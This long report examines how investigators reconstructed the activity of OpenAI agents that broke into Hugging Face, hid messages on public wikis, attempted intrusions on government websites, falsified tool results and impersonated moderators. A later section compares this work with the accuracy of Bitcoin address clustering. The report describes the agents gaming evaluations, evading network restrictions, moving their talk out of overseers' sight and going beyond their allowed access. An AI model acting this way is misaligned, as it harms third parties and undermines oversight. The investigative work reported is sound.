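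The two accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's team could read the agents' reasoning and found that many already had a way to produce the flags. These agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to learn how it worked. The team used analysis agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or transcripts of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30%.

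The team did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given its records, but an agent that downloads a private dataset of earlier attempts leaves the same log entries whether it wants the answers or clues about the scoring.

### OpenAI's reconstruction

OpenAI had access to far more than either of the others. Its report starts with agents leaving notes for one another during training in May and continues through the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both the notes and the compromise. OpenAI also gives more detail about the damage. It says agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR relied on the two companies for some of these technical details, so its report does not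 independently confirm those.

OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on July 10. METR says an agent found two that worked. OpenAI says an agent found 14 in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The two organizations may have counted different things, so one figure can't replace the other.

The disagreement about falsified records is more serious. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, in which case METR did not receive the most reliable record.

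Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI chose the dates in scope, provided METR's data and used METR's findings in its own report. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also says that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

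OpenAI's report also shows that having the records wasn't enough to prevent the break-in. On June 27, two weeks earlier, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After agents caused the repository to fail on July 4, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that allowed this and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

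## How much can outsiders establish from public traces alone?

Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI used private records to reconstruct the July attack. In September and October 2026, several groups without access to OpenAI's transcripts reconstructed other agent activity from records anyone could find online.

The first report was collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on September 4. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSE wiki, a German-language site that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents had to answer timed questions by looking up facts on the web. OpenAI had meant to give them read-only web access, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and advice.

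Other groups studied services that open a web page on a user's behalf and keep a public record of the visit. These services include urlquery.net, which scans web addresses for security threats, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published two reports on agents that used these services to reach other sites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) wrote the first, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, and the same lead researchers published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* a week later. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, spent 48 hours on similar records, and Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) described the results in *Rogue Agents Investigation*.

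| Investigators | Public records | Main findings | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Arx and colleagues | Wiki edits and visitor addresses | Agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions | The agents' reasoning, and whether OpenAI was training or testing them |
| Transluce | Scan reports and archived requests | Apparently failed hacking attempts against five organizations | Who ran some of the agents, and what they did in private scans |
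| Asymmetric Security | Scan reports, archived requests and wiki posts | Activity on the websites of 55 organizations, including access to test systems | Whether agents reached sensitive data |

### What a post establishes

A wiki post is good evidence that somebody wrote certain words at a certain time, but weaker evidence that the words were true. On June 20, one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. Confirming that claim would take the second agent's transcript or OpenAI's network records.

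The wiki's moderators had deleted many of the agents' pages, and Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most, but not all, of them from the edit history. DSE wiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saves those longer than 100. This biases the surviving record toward long edits, because a short reply such as "that worked" is more likely to be lost than a long list of answers.

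A bigger uncertainty is how many message boards nobody found. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the team asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list types of site where agents might be able to post, then checked them. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers had linked the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The outsiders also had no transcripts to match against the posts, so they couldn't repeat METR's check of how complete its evidence was.

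### What a request establishes

Archived requests are closer to a tool log, since each one contains the address the agent requested and often the reply. They can also reveal the agent's task. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Cable and colleagues found that the codes for the year, the measure and the states matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google. The question was which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

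This is plan recognition done by hand, and it is convincing because few other tasks would need that combination of codes. It didn't explain the series of odd state-code values that agents sent in the 40 seconds before an agent tried to trick the site's database into ignoring its filters. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of those values is unclear without the agents' reasoning.

Some surviving records are detailed. Majid and colleagues found a scan report that preserved a program an agent had written to query a test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. They could tell that the program opened a spreadsheet of monthly prescriptions, read one worksheet and averaged 12 values in each matching row. As far as they know, the data was already public. In the terms used for agent logs, this record has high fidelity, but nobody knows the action coverage of the collection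 it came from.

A request also doesn't show that an attack worked. Arquivo.pt preserved 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada from May 28 and June 9 that agents made while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues classified 13 of them as attacks, all apparently unsuccessful. Majid and colleagues found attempts to open configuration files on Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, but no evidence that any succeeded.

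News coverage sometimes failed to distinguish an attempted hack from a successful one. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) refers to reports that OpenAI's agents "hacked" the Department of Education, but Transluce and Asymmetric Security had both found only an attempt.

### Why the public record couldn't clear the agents

Neither group could rule out a successful attack that left no public trace. Cable and colleagues note that agents may have succeeded through private scans or by other means. Majid and colleagues found that records of some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible, and conclude that public information alone can't rule out access to sensitive data. As with an agent's own log, the absence of a successful attack from these records is weak evidence that none happened, because a successful attack may have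 been less likely than a failed one to remain visible.

Intent is even harder to establish. Smalley writes that the agents used unusual tactics "to erase records of the activity", which implies a purpose. Majid and colleagues are more careful and describe only what happened to the records. Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson told the Financial Times it was possible that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks.

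That is possible, but an agent might also choose a service because it works, without knowing or caring how long the service keeps records. Both agents would leave the same public traces. Full transcripts could help distinguish them if they contained the agents' reasoning, as the transcripts METR read did.

### Who was running the agents?

Outsiders working from public traces can easily confuse which model acted with which organization ran it. Any customer can run a publicly available OpenAI model, so identifying the model wouldn't identify the operator.

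A clue is useful only if it is more common under one explanation than under the others. Suppose an investigator thinks an agent is equally likely to be OpenAI's or another operator's, then finds a clue that 90% of OpenAI's agents would leave but only 30% of other operators' agents would. The odds that the agent is OpenAI's become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 90%. But if the second clue always accompanies the first, as when an agent puts the same name in two places, the probability stays at 75%.

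The agents on the wiki used more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, though, and the agents themselves impersonated the wiki's moderators.

Models can also misidentify themselves. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tried more than 2,600 times to get data from the Chinese mapping service Amap between September 28 and October 8. Some called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model, but the investigators think this was probably wrong. The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud, in an environment consistent with that of Tencent's AI group, Hunyuan.

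About 98.5% of the wiki edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, SiliconANGLE reported. This is consistent with OpenAI as the source, but also with any of Azure's many other customers. Visits from addresses that Von Arx and colleagues linked to OpenAI itself are more specific evidence. The first was on June 21, and 33 such addresses visited on June 26.

The agents abruptly stopped editing on June 22, the day after the first of those visits, having edited on 26 of the previous 30 days. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. Cable and colleagues found that thousands of similar requests through urlquery.net, aimed at many of the same data sources, collapsed on the same day. The simultaneous loss of traffic on two unrelated services is good evidence of a single operator, but weaker evidence of an intervention, because a training run or a test could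 have ended.

Shared questions can link two sets of traces, especially if the questions are obscure. But they identify an operator only if nobody else is working on them, and DeepSearchQA is a public benchmark whose questions anyone can run. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the benchmark question. This ties the tag to the question but doesn't establish that OpenAI was asking it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a later case in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs, as well as other cases in which the model and operator are unknown.

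Similar methods can also wrongly suggest that agents are connected. The agents in the July attack began their messages with "zz", probably so that they would appear at the top of a list. A wiki agent gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" because a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Despite the similar prefixes, Von Arx and colleagues think the two groups were probably separate. The Tencent agents also used urlquery.net, so use of that service is now only weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement.

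An impostor was always an unlikely explanation for the wiki. The posts began in May, before the Hugging Face attack, when there was no story to imitate yet, and an impostor would have had to write thousands of them on a site almost nobody read. An ordinary customer running an OpenAI model on Azure would have been harder to rule out using only names and addresses. The visits from OpenAI and the sudden stop count against that explanation, though OpenAI could also have been investigating a customer.

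OpenAI's confirmation settled the question for the wiki, but not for everything that resembled it.

| Activity | Basis for linking it to OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki posts | Names, addresses, timing | OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own |
| Attempt on the Australian health institute | Same targets, methods and period as the wiki agents | Australia announced intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI acknowledged involvement |
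| Attempt on Data USA, a public data site | Same as above | The link to the confirmed wiki agents is Transluce's inference |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | Similar activity, but no direct link to the wiki agents | Transluce left it out of its direct attribution |
| Attempt on the US Department of Education | "oai" tags and similar methods | The department reported no impact on its services |
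| Attempt on Library and Archives Canada | Similar methods and period | Canada reported no indication of a breach, and OpenAI was reviewing the claim |

Transluce said of the last case that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". It is fairly confident about agent activity from March 6, 2026, but less confident that simpler searches in November 2025 came from the same agents.

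Willison quotes Reuters as reporting that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that attempts to widen the investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation but, according to SiliconANGLE, acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The visitor addresses suggest that people at OpenAI opened the wiki in June, but they don't show whether senior staff understood what they were looking at.

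### Asking the agents

Eicher and colleagues could question agents that were still running, which even METR couldn't do. After a message suggested that the agents had seen a preliminary report about them, the investigators added text to the page that was invisible to people but readable by agents. The text offered help with retrieving web data, and some agents replied.

One agent said it was checking a public fact about a tourist site and running in a restricted Tencent environment, but declined to give technical details, citing security. Its answer was more useful than a name alone because it agreed with other evidence about where the code ran. But the investigators had already published a report that agents could read, so the answer isn't fully independent confirmation of their findings. Publishing an investigation while the agents are still running can change the traces investigators collect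 later.

### What other records added

Governments could check their own systems, but some of their statements covered less than outsiders wanted to know. The US Department of Education said it had observed no impact on its services. That alone doesn't establish that nobody gained access, because a website can run normally while someone copies data from it. Canada's security agency addressed the question of a breach directly, saying it had no indication of one, according to Nichols (2026) in *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* that OpenAI was still reviewing the claim.

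In Australia, non-public records showed more serious access than Transluce had found. Its September 23 report described a failed attempt on the health institute. That same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government information. The affected systems included a Medicare statistics portal, which was not among the three targets in Transluce's report.

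OpenAI disclosed another case on October 2, the day after Asymmetric warned that it couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. OpenAI said its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical bushfire data in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian. OpenAI discovered this only on September 29, and told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive such a notice since the start of September.

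OpenAI found the New South Wales case during a much larger review of its agents' activity. It said it had to examine 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26, including four Australian government bodies.

That total can't be compared directly with Asymmetric's 55. Asymmetric counted organizations whose sites appeared in public traces, while OpenAI counted those it had decided to notify, and a notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent broke in. Someone with both lists could measure their overlap, which would be more informative than the totals. Using that overlap to estimate how many organizations both lists missed, a method called capture-recapture, would still be risky, because noisy activity is probably more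 likely to appear on both lists than a few quiet requests.

OpenAI had the records, but on September 25, two months after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it was still trying to establish the full scope of its agents' activity, according to people briefed on the matter (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). That day OpenAI also said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether any identified real people, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for matching traces.

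OpenAI's summaries also need careful reading. In September, OpenAI said its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", as PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reported. That doesn't exclude smaller or less severe intrusions. According to Smalley, OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion since mid-August. The review was still finding new cases in early October, so its earlier findings are only a minimum for what the agents had done.

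## How does blockchain tracing infer who did what, and why compare it with agent logs?

The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents could see many actions but had to work out who was behind them. People who trace cryptocurrency have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade, and they can sometimes check their answers. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) checked one tracing rule against addresses that European cryptocurrency services had to report by law. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) used data on three criminal services that police had seized. Few investigators of agents have ground truth like this, so blockchain tracing's record is useful to them if the two problems are similar enough.

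### How a Bitcoin transaction works

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or company runs. A network of computers keeps a public ledger of its transactions, called the blockchain because it stores them in blocks that each refer to the one before. The ledger records money under addresses, which are somewhat like account numbers, except that anyone can create as many as they like without giving a name. Each address has a private key, a secret number that its holder needs to spend the money. A wallet is software that creates addresses and stores their keys.

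An address holds separate sums, one for each payment it has received. A transaction has inputs, which are the sums being spent, and outputs, which are the new sums and the addresses that receive them. The sender has to spend each input in full. Someone who has received 3 bitcoins in one payment and wants to pay 1 therefore makes a transaction with an input of 3 and two outputs, 1 for the recipient and 2 that return to the sender as change (ignoring the small transaction fee). Many wallets send the change to a new address, and the ledger doesn't mark which output is the change.

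Anyone can therefore see how much money moved between which addresses, and when, but not who controls the addresses. Chain analysis is the practice of inferring who controls them and where the money went. It relies on clustering heuristics, which are rules for grouping addresses that probably have the same owner.

### Four rules and what they assume

The most widely used rule is co-spending. If several addresses supply inputs to one transaction, the analyst assumes they have the same owner, because each input needs a signature from its own private key and people rarely share keys with strangers. The assumption fails when several people build a joint transaction and each signs for their own input, or when someone gives their keys to another party. For example, the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange once let customers import private keys from their own wallets. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable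 Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, found a group of more than 10 million addresses associated with Mt. Gox and excluded it from part of their analysis because this feature had created false links.

Co-spending can't link an address that has never spent money alongside another. Change detection fills some of these gaps by adding one of a transaction's output addresses to the sender's group. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) treated an output as change if its address had never appeared before and all the other output addresses had. It skipped transactions that visibly returned money to an input address. The rule assumes that there is change and that the sender's wallet creates a new address for it. If the sender reuses an old address for change and the recipient uses a new one, the rule wrongly adds the recipient's address to the sender's group.

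Tracers find peel chains by following the change from one transaction to the next. Suppose a service with 100 bitcoins pays a customer 2 and gets 98 back as change, then pays another customer 5 out of the 98 and gets 93 back. After many such steps, it has "peeled" a large sum into small payments. A tracer who follows the change assumes that the same owner made every transaction, and after one wrong step, the tracer is following somebody else's money. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 50 in a row are right is about 60%.

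In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) try to avoid wrong steps by using the owner's habits, such as the type of address and the technical settings of earlier transactions. Their program follows an output only if it alone fits those habits. This assumes that owners are consistent and have different habits from the people they pay. In one case study, they traced money backwards from a 2011 deposit into Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' money to hide its origin. All transactions in 2011 looked alike on the features the program used, so it could have kept going back indefinitely without detecting a change of owner. The researchers were more confident in the result because several paths led back to the same withdrawal from Mt. Gox.

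Other rules are tailored to the behavior of one service. Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software, used such rules in the US case against Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog. In a 2023 ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*, Judge Randolph Moss compared these rules to identifying bank robbers by how soon after a robbery they open a new account. If one gang opens an account within 48 hours and another within 24, the timing helps tell them apart. The rules depend on each service keeping to its pattern and on other services not sharing it.

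Moss allowed only Sterlingov's lawyers and their experts to see the exact settings, because criminals who knew them could change their behavior. The rules are therefore hard for anyone else to check. Anyone can, however, look up the transaction behind a co-spending link. A 2024 opinion in the same case, quoted in *Heuristic*, a law firm's guide, says that a person with the public data, pencil, paper and enough hours could check the software's results for a particular group.

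### From a group to a name

Analysts can't get names from these rules alone, so they also need information from outside the ledger. Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, which let them label 1,070 addresses by hand. They then extended each label to the rest of its group, naming more than 1.8 million addresses. With this method, one wrong label misnames a whole group.

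The investigation of Wall Street Market, an illegal online marketplace, shows how police combine the two types of evidence. According to *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (Deuber, Gruber and colleagues, 2023), an administrator called "TheOne" had the same encryption key as "dudebuy", a user of an earlier marketplace. Investigators traced money from dudebuy's refund wallet to payments made through a payment company, whose records contained an email address linked to a suspect. Part of the trail passed through a mixing service. The criminal complaint didn't explain how investigators followed the money through it. It stated only that the software they used had been reliable in other cases, which doesn't show that it was right in this one.

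### Merging six addresses

Suppose a customer controls addresses A, B, C and D, and a shop controls E and F. The analyst doesn't know this and starts with six separate addresses.

| Transaction | Inputs | Outputs | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3), B (4) | E (5), C (2) | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}, {F} |
| 2 | E (5), F (1) | D (2), E (4) | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E, F} |
| 3 | C (2), D (2) | F (4) | {A, B, C, D}, {E, F} |

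In transaction 1, the customer pays the shop 5 bitcoins, spending from A and B together, so co-spending joins A and B. Change detection adds C to their group because C has never appeared before and E has. In transaction 2, the shop refunds 2 bitcoins to D and keeps the rest, which joins E and F. In transaction 3, the customer spends from C and D together, so D joins the customer's group even though it has never appeared in a transaction with A or B.

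The groups are now correct. But suppose that A later receives more money, and the customer and the shop pay a supplier together from A and F. Co-spending then wrongly merges the groups of four and two addresses into one group of six, which creates 4 × 2 = 8 false pairs. If the shop were a drug market, the customer would appear to run it. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong groupings can lead to false convictions.

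### How small errors accumulate

Even a very accurate rule makes mistakes if an analyst applies it often enough. If each merge has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that 1,000 merges are all correct is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Errors often aren't independent, since one unusual wallet can cause the same mistake many times. Some errors also matter much more than others. Wrongly adding a rarely used address to an exchange's group may hardly matter, but wrongly merging two exchanges' groups combines all their customers' deposits and withdrawals.

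Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that a cautious version of their change rule was wrong only 0.17% of the time, but that meant 7,382 errors among more than 4 million labels. They counted an error only when a supposed change address later received another payment, so the true number may have been higher. One resulting group contained 1.6 million addresses, including those of Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the illegal marketplace Silk Road. Some of the false links came from wallets that let users choose where their change went. The researchers had to tighten the rule again and remove some of the remaining errors by hand.

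Eight years later, a better method had the same problem. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) trained a model to identify change and tuned it so that it mistook a payment for change only 0.044% of the time. At that rate, it would make more than 100,000 mistakes on the about 300 million transactions they applied it to. Of the 273 groups they could match to known services, 113 ended up in one giant group.

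They largely fixed this by also using evidence that addresses had different owners. When the model was almost certain that an output was a payment, they kept the sender's and recipient's groups separate. Only seven wrong merges between known services remained, although the restriction probably blocked some correct merges too.

A sudden merger of two large groups is a warning sign. Harrigan and Fretter found that groups usually grow one address at a time, so they suggest flagging the rare transactions that join two large groups. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses machine learning to look for suspicious merges within existing groups.

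### How far the comparison with agent logs holds

Reconstructing an agent's actions is most like blockchain tracing when an investigator has to sort mixed tool calls into jobs. A shared identifier links two tool calls, just as a shared transaction links two addresses, and false links spread in the same way. If a scaffold gives two jobs the same session number, an investigator who groups actions by session will merge everything connected to either job. Möser and Narayanan's fix should also work for agent logs. An investigator who knows that two actions came from different jobs, perhaps because they ran under different permissions, can use this to block a false merge.

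Both kinds of investigator also rely on habits that may change. *SoK* (Deuber, Ronge and Rückert, 2022) reviewed the assumptions used to identify cryptocurrency users and judged those about user behavior the least reliable. Behavior changes over time, and investigators rarely have ground truth from the period they are studying. For example, Möser and Narayanan found that some clues, including whether an amount was a round number, became less useful over the years. An agent's habits can change suddenly if its developer updates the model or the scaffold.

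Habits also aren't always distinctive. In Kappos and colleagues' set of 120 groups, 26 had identical technical features, which matched the default settings of the standard Bitcoin wallet. Thousands of agents may run the same model with the same tools, so their habits could show which model acted but not which run. Attribution from behavior alone is therefore probably less accurate for agents than for Bitcoin users.

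The biggest difference is that the ledger includes every transaction made on the blockchain, so an analyst can be sure that a payment missing from it didn't happen there. The ledger is also very hard to alter, because many computers hold copies and each block depends on those before it. The analyst therefore knows what happened on the blockchain and only has to infer who did it, while an overseer with an incomplete agent log may have to infer both what happened and who did it.

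Missing entries also weaken the grouping rules. If transaction 3 were missing from the example, the analyst could not link D to the customer's other addresses. Gaps in an agent's log can likewise make one job look like several. Similar rules would therefore probably be less accurate on agent logs than on blockchains.

Ledger entries are also more trustworthy than agent log entries. Spending money from an address requires a valid signature from that address's key. Most agent logs have no such protection, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own tool results. This too should make reconstruction from agent logs less accurate.

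The ledger's advantage disappears once activity leaves the blockchain. If two customers of the same exchange trade with each other, the exchange can update its internal accounts without making a Bitcoin transaction. People can also transfer bitcoins by handing over the private key. Casascius, for example, sold physical coins with keys inside, and each sale gave the buyer control of the bitcoins without being recorded on the ledger. In these cases the tracer needs records from elsewhere, as does an overseer whose agent used a side channel.

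Other differences favor agent logs, at least for the agent's developer. A payment of 2 bitcoins looks the same on the ledger whether it is a refund or a bribe, whereas a transcript may show what the agent was trying to do. The developer also usually knows which run produced the transcript. With intact transcripts, a developer should therefore establish who acted, and often why, more accurately than a blockchain analyst can. Outsiders without transcripts may be worse off than the analyst, who at least has a complete public ledger.

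A developer can also rerun the model on the same task hundreds of times with complete logging, delete some log entries and measure how often a rule for filling the gaps gives the right answer. Blockchain analysts can create test cases by making their own payments, as Meiklejohn and colleagues did, but they can't make a drug market repeat last year's transactions. Reruns won't recover the agent's original actions, but they should help developers choose better rules and estimate their error rates, as long as the agent behaves as it did originally. An agent that hid its actions the first time might not do so when its developer is recording everything.

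## How accurate is blockchain tracing when checked against the truth?

A researcher needs to know which addresses someone actually controlled to check a tracer's conclusions. Criminals hide that information, and companies that sell tracing software seldom share what they have collected. Researchers have therefore had to get ground truth from unusual sources, each of which leaves some people out.

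| Study | Source of ground truth | Who is probably underrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbertsen and colleagues | Records of three criminal services that police seized | Services that police never caught |
| Müller and colleagues | Addresses that European services had to report by law | Services that don't report |
| Möser and Narayanan | Later transactions that revealed earlier change addresses | People who never reuse an address |
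| Kappos and colleagues | Groups of addresses that Chainalysis had verified by hand | Individuals, and services that don't cooperate |

According to Kappos and colleagues, an earlier study by Jonas Nick exploited a flaw in a lightweight wallet program to obtain the addresses in 37,585 ordinary users' wallets. Co-spending alone could link more than 69% of the addresses on average.

### What Chainalysis found of three seized services

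*Ghost Clusters* is the most direct of these tests because it checks the product that investigators use. Lubbertsen and colleagues compared Chainalysis's attributions with records from BestMixer, a mixing service, and from Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, two illegal marketplaces. Moen (2025) writes in *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study* that the servers police seized gave the researchers every address each service controlled.

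Chainalysis's true positive rate, the share of a service's real addresses that it attributed to that service, ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%. False positives, addresses it wrongly attributed to a service, were below 0.5%.

For a service with 10,000 addresses, Chainalysis would find 9,485 in the best result and 2,454 in the weakest. If the 0.5% is a share of the addresses that Chainalysis attributed, only about 12 of the addresses it named in the weakest case would be wrong. Its recall (the true positive rate) could then be below 25% while its precision (the share of named addresses that really belong to the service) is above 99%.

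The meaning of a false positive rate depends heavily on its denominator, which in statistics is usually all the addresses that don't belong to the service. Bitcoin has hundreds of millions of those. If there were 300 million, a 0.5% rate would mean 1.5 million wrong attributions. Lubbertsen and colleagues describe Chainalysis's results as a reliable lower bound, which makes sense only if few of its attributions are wrong.

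With a lower bound, an investigator can be fairly confident that a named address belongs to the market, but can't assume that an unnamed one doesn't. Suppose the investigator gives an address a 10% chance of belonging to the market, then learns that Chainalysis hasn't attributed it to the market. The probability falls to about 0.6% if the true positive rate is 94.85%, but only to 7.7% if the rate is 24.54%. The same calculation applies to an agent log that shows no upload. An investigator looking at a market that is still running wouldn't know which rate was closer to the truth.

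Lubbertsen and colleagues interviewed front-line law enforcement officers about how they trace cryptocurrency, then chose three measures to match that work. Address overlap compares the vendor's list of a service's addresses with the real list. The other two concern the money that flowed through the addresses and the roles they played in the service.

These measures can differ because some addresses matter more than others. Suppose a market collects its customers' deposits at one central address before paying its sellers. A tracer who finds that address can see most of the market's income even after missing most of the deposit addresses, while one who finds 95% of the deposit addresses but misses the central one may lose track of the money one step later. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that high coverage depended on attributing certain key addresses.

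The researchers also found that coverage changed over time, so a percentage measured for one period may not hold for another. When they added a second tracing company, they found it hard to generalize from one provider to the next. The percentages describe Chainalysis's attributions as a whole, which combine several grouping rules with labels from outside the ledger, so they are not error rates for co-spending or any other single rule.

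### How the vendor reports its accuracy

Moen's article, which draws on Chainalysis, correctly gives the true positive rate as "up to 94.85%", but the rate for one of the three services was about a quarter of that.

Chainalysis goes further on its own website, where it advertises 95% coverage of illicit addresses and a false positive rate of about 0.01%, both "independently validated". The 95% matches the best of the three results in *Ghost Clusters* but doesn't reflect coverage of the other services well. The study's upper limit for the false positive rate is 0.5%, 50 times the advertised rate.

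Chainalysis also points out that many of the exchanges it tracks are customers that share thousands of addresses with it every day, so it can continually check its address groups against them. This is good evidence about exchanges but much weaker evidence about drug markets, which don't send Chainalysis their address lists. Thomson Reuters credits the company with being one of the few to undergo a peer-reviewed study, but notes that the study covered a tiny sample of its data.

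### Services that were never caught

The sample is small and not random, since it consists of three services that police seized. If services that are easier to trace are also easier to catch, results from seized services will overstate how accurate tracing is.

Suppose there are 100 criminal services. Tracing finds 90% of the addresses of 50 of them and 20% of the addresses of the other 50. Police seize 40 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. A researcher who studied all 45 seized services would find an average recall of 82%, but the average for the 55 still running would be 33%. Studying more seized services would make the 82% more precise without bringing it closer to 33%. The bias would be smaller if police usually seized services through means unrelated to tracing, such as informants.

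An overseer who tests a reconstruction method only on agents already caught misbehaving has the same problem, since those agents may have left unusually good records.

*Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, raises the related objection that police had seized all three services long before the study, so companies that build tracing software could have used what was known about those services to develop it. If they did, the study wouldn't show how the software performs on a new service. The article's writers had contributed to a court brief criticizing Chainalysis's tools.

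This could well have raised the best result. It explains the results as a whole less convincingly, because a company that had copied the seized address lists would have found far more than 24.54% of the addresses in the weakest case. The article also treats the study as a test of co-spending alone, although Chainalysis says it uses hundreds of rules tailored to particular services.

The same paper also reports a test on data that no vendor had seen. The test used transactions from 10 pools of Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum, rewritten by formula as Bitcoin-style joint transactions. The co-spending rule wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses and missed at least 18% of the service's own. In four pools, both error rates were above 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each address.

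They admit that the test is harsh, because co-spending assumes that one person controls all the inputs, which is false by construction in this data. The test therefore shows that the rule can fail badly, which was already clear from how the rule works, but not how often it fails in real cases. More usefully, they point out that an investigator may not know whether co-spending works on an unfamiliar service.

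### Change addresses revealed by later transactions

Möser and Narayanan built a much larger test set without using anyone's private records. Suppose a customer spends from addresses A and B, and the wallet sends the change to a new address, C. A month later, the customer spends from C and A together. Co-spending puts C in the same group as A, so C must have been the change in the first transaction. Researchers can then test whether a change-detection rule would have picked C in that transaction.

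The researchers considered only transactions with two outputs, which make up about three quarters of all Bitcoin transactions, and assumed that exactly one output was change. The ledger up to June 2021 contained 53.41 million candidates. They removed about 18 million of these, mostly because the change address was already known when the transaction took place, which would have made the test too easy. The gambling service SatoshiDice alone accounted for 5.77 million transactions that reused only 50 change addresses. They also removed transactions in which both outputs went back to the sender's group, and those from groups that co-spending had probably merged by mistake. That left 35.26 million transactions from 3.6 million groups.

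This ground truth isn't fully independent, because it comes from co-spending. If co-spending wrongly links C to A, the ground truth is wrong too, and a rule that makes the same mistake counts as correct. The sample also overrepresents people who reuse addresses and combine many inputs. In the test set, 38.9% of transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the transactions whose change remained unknown.

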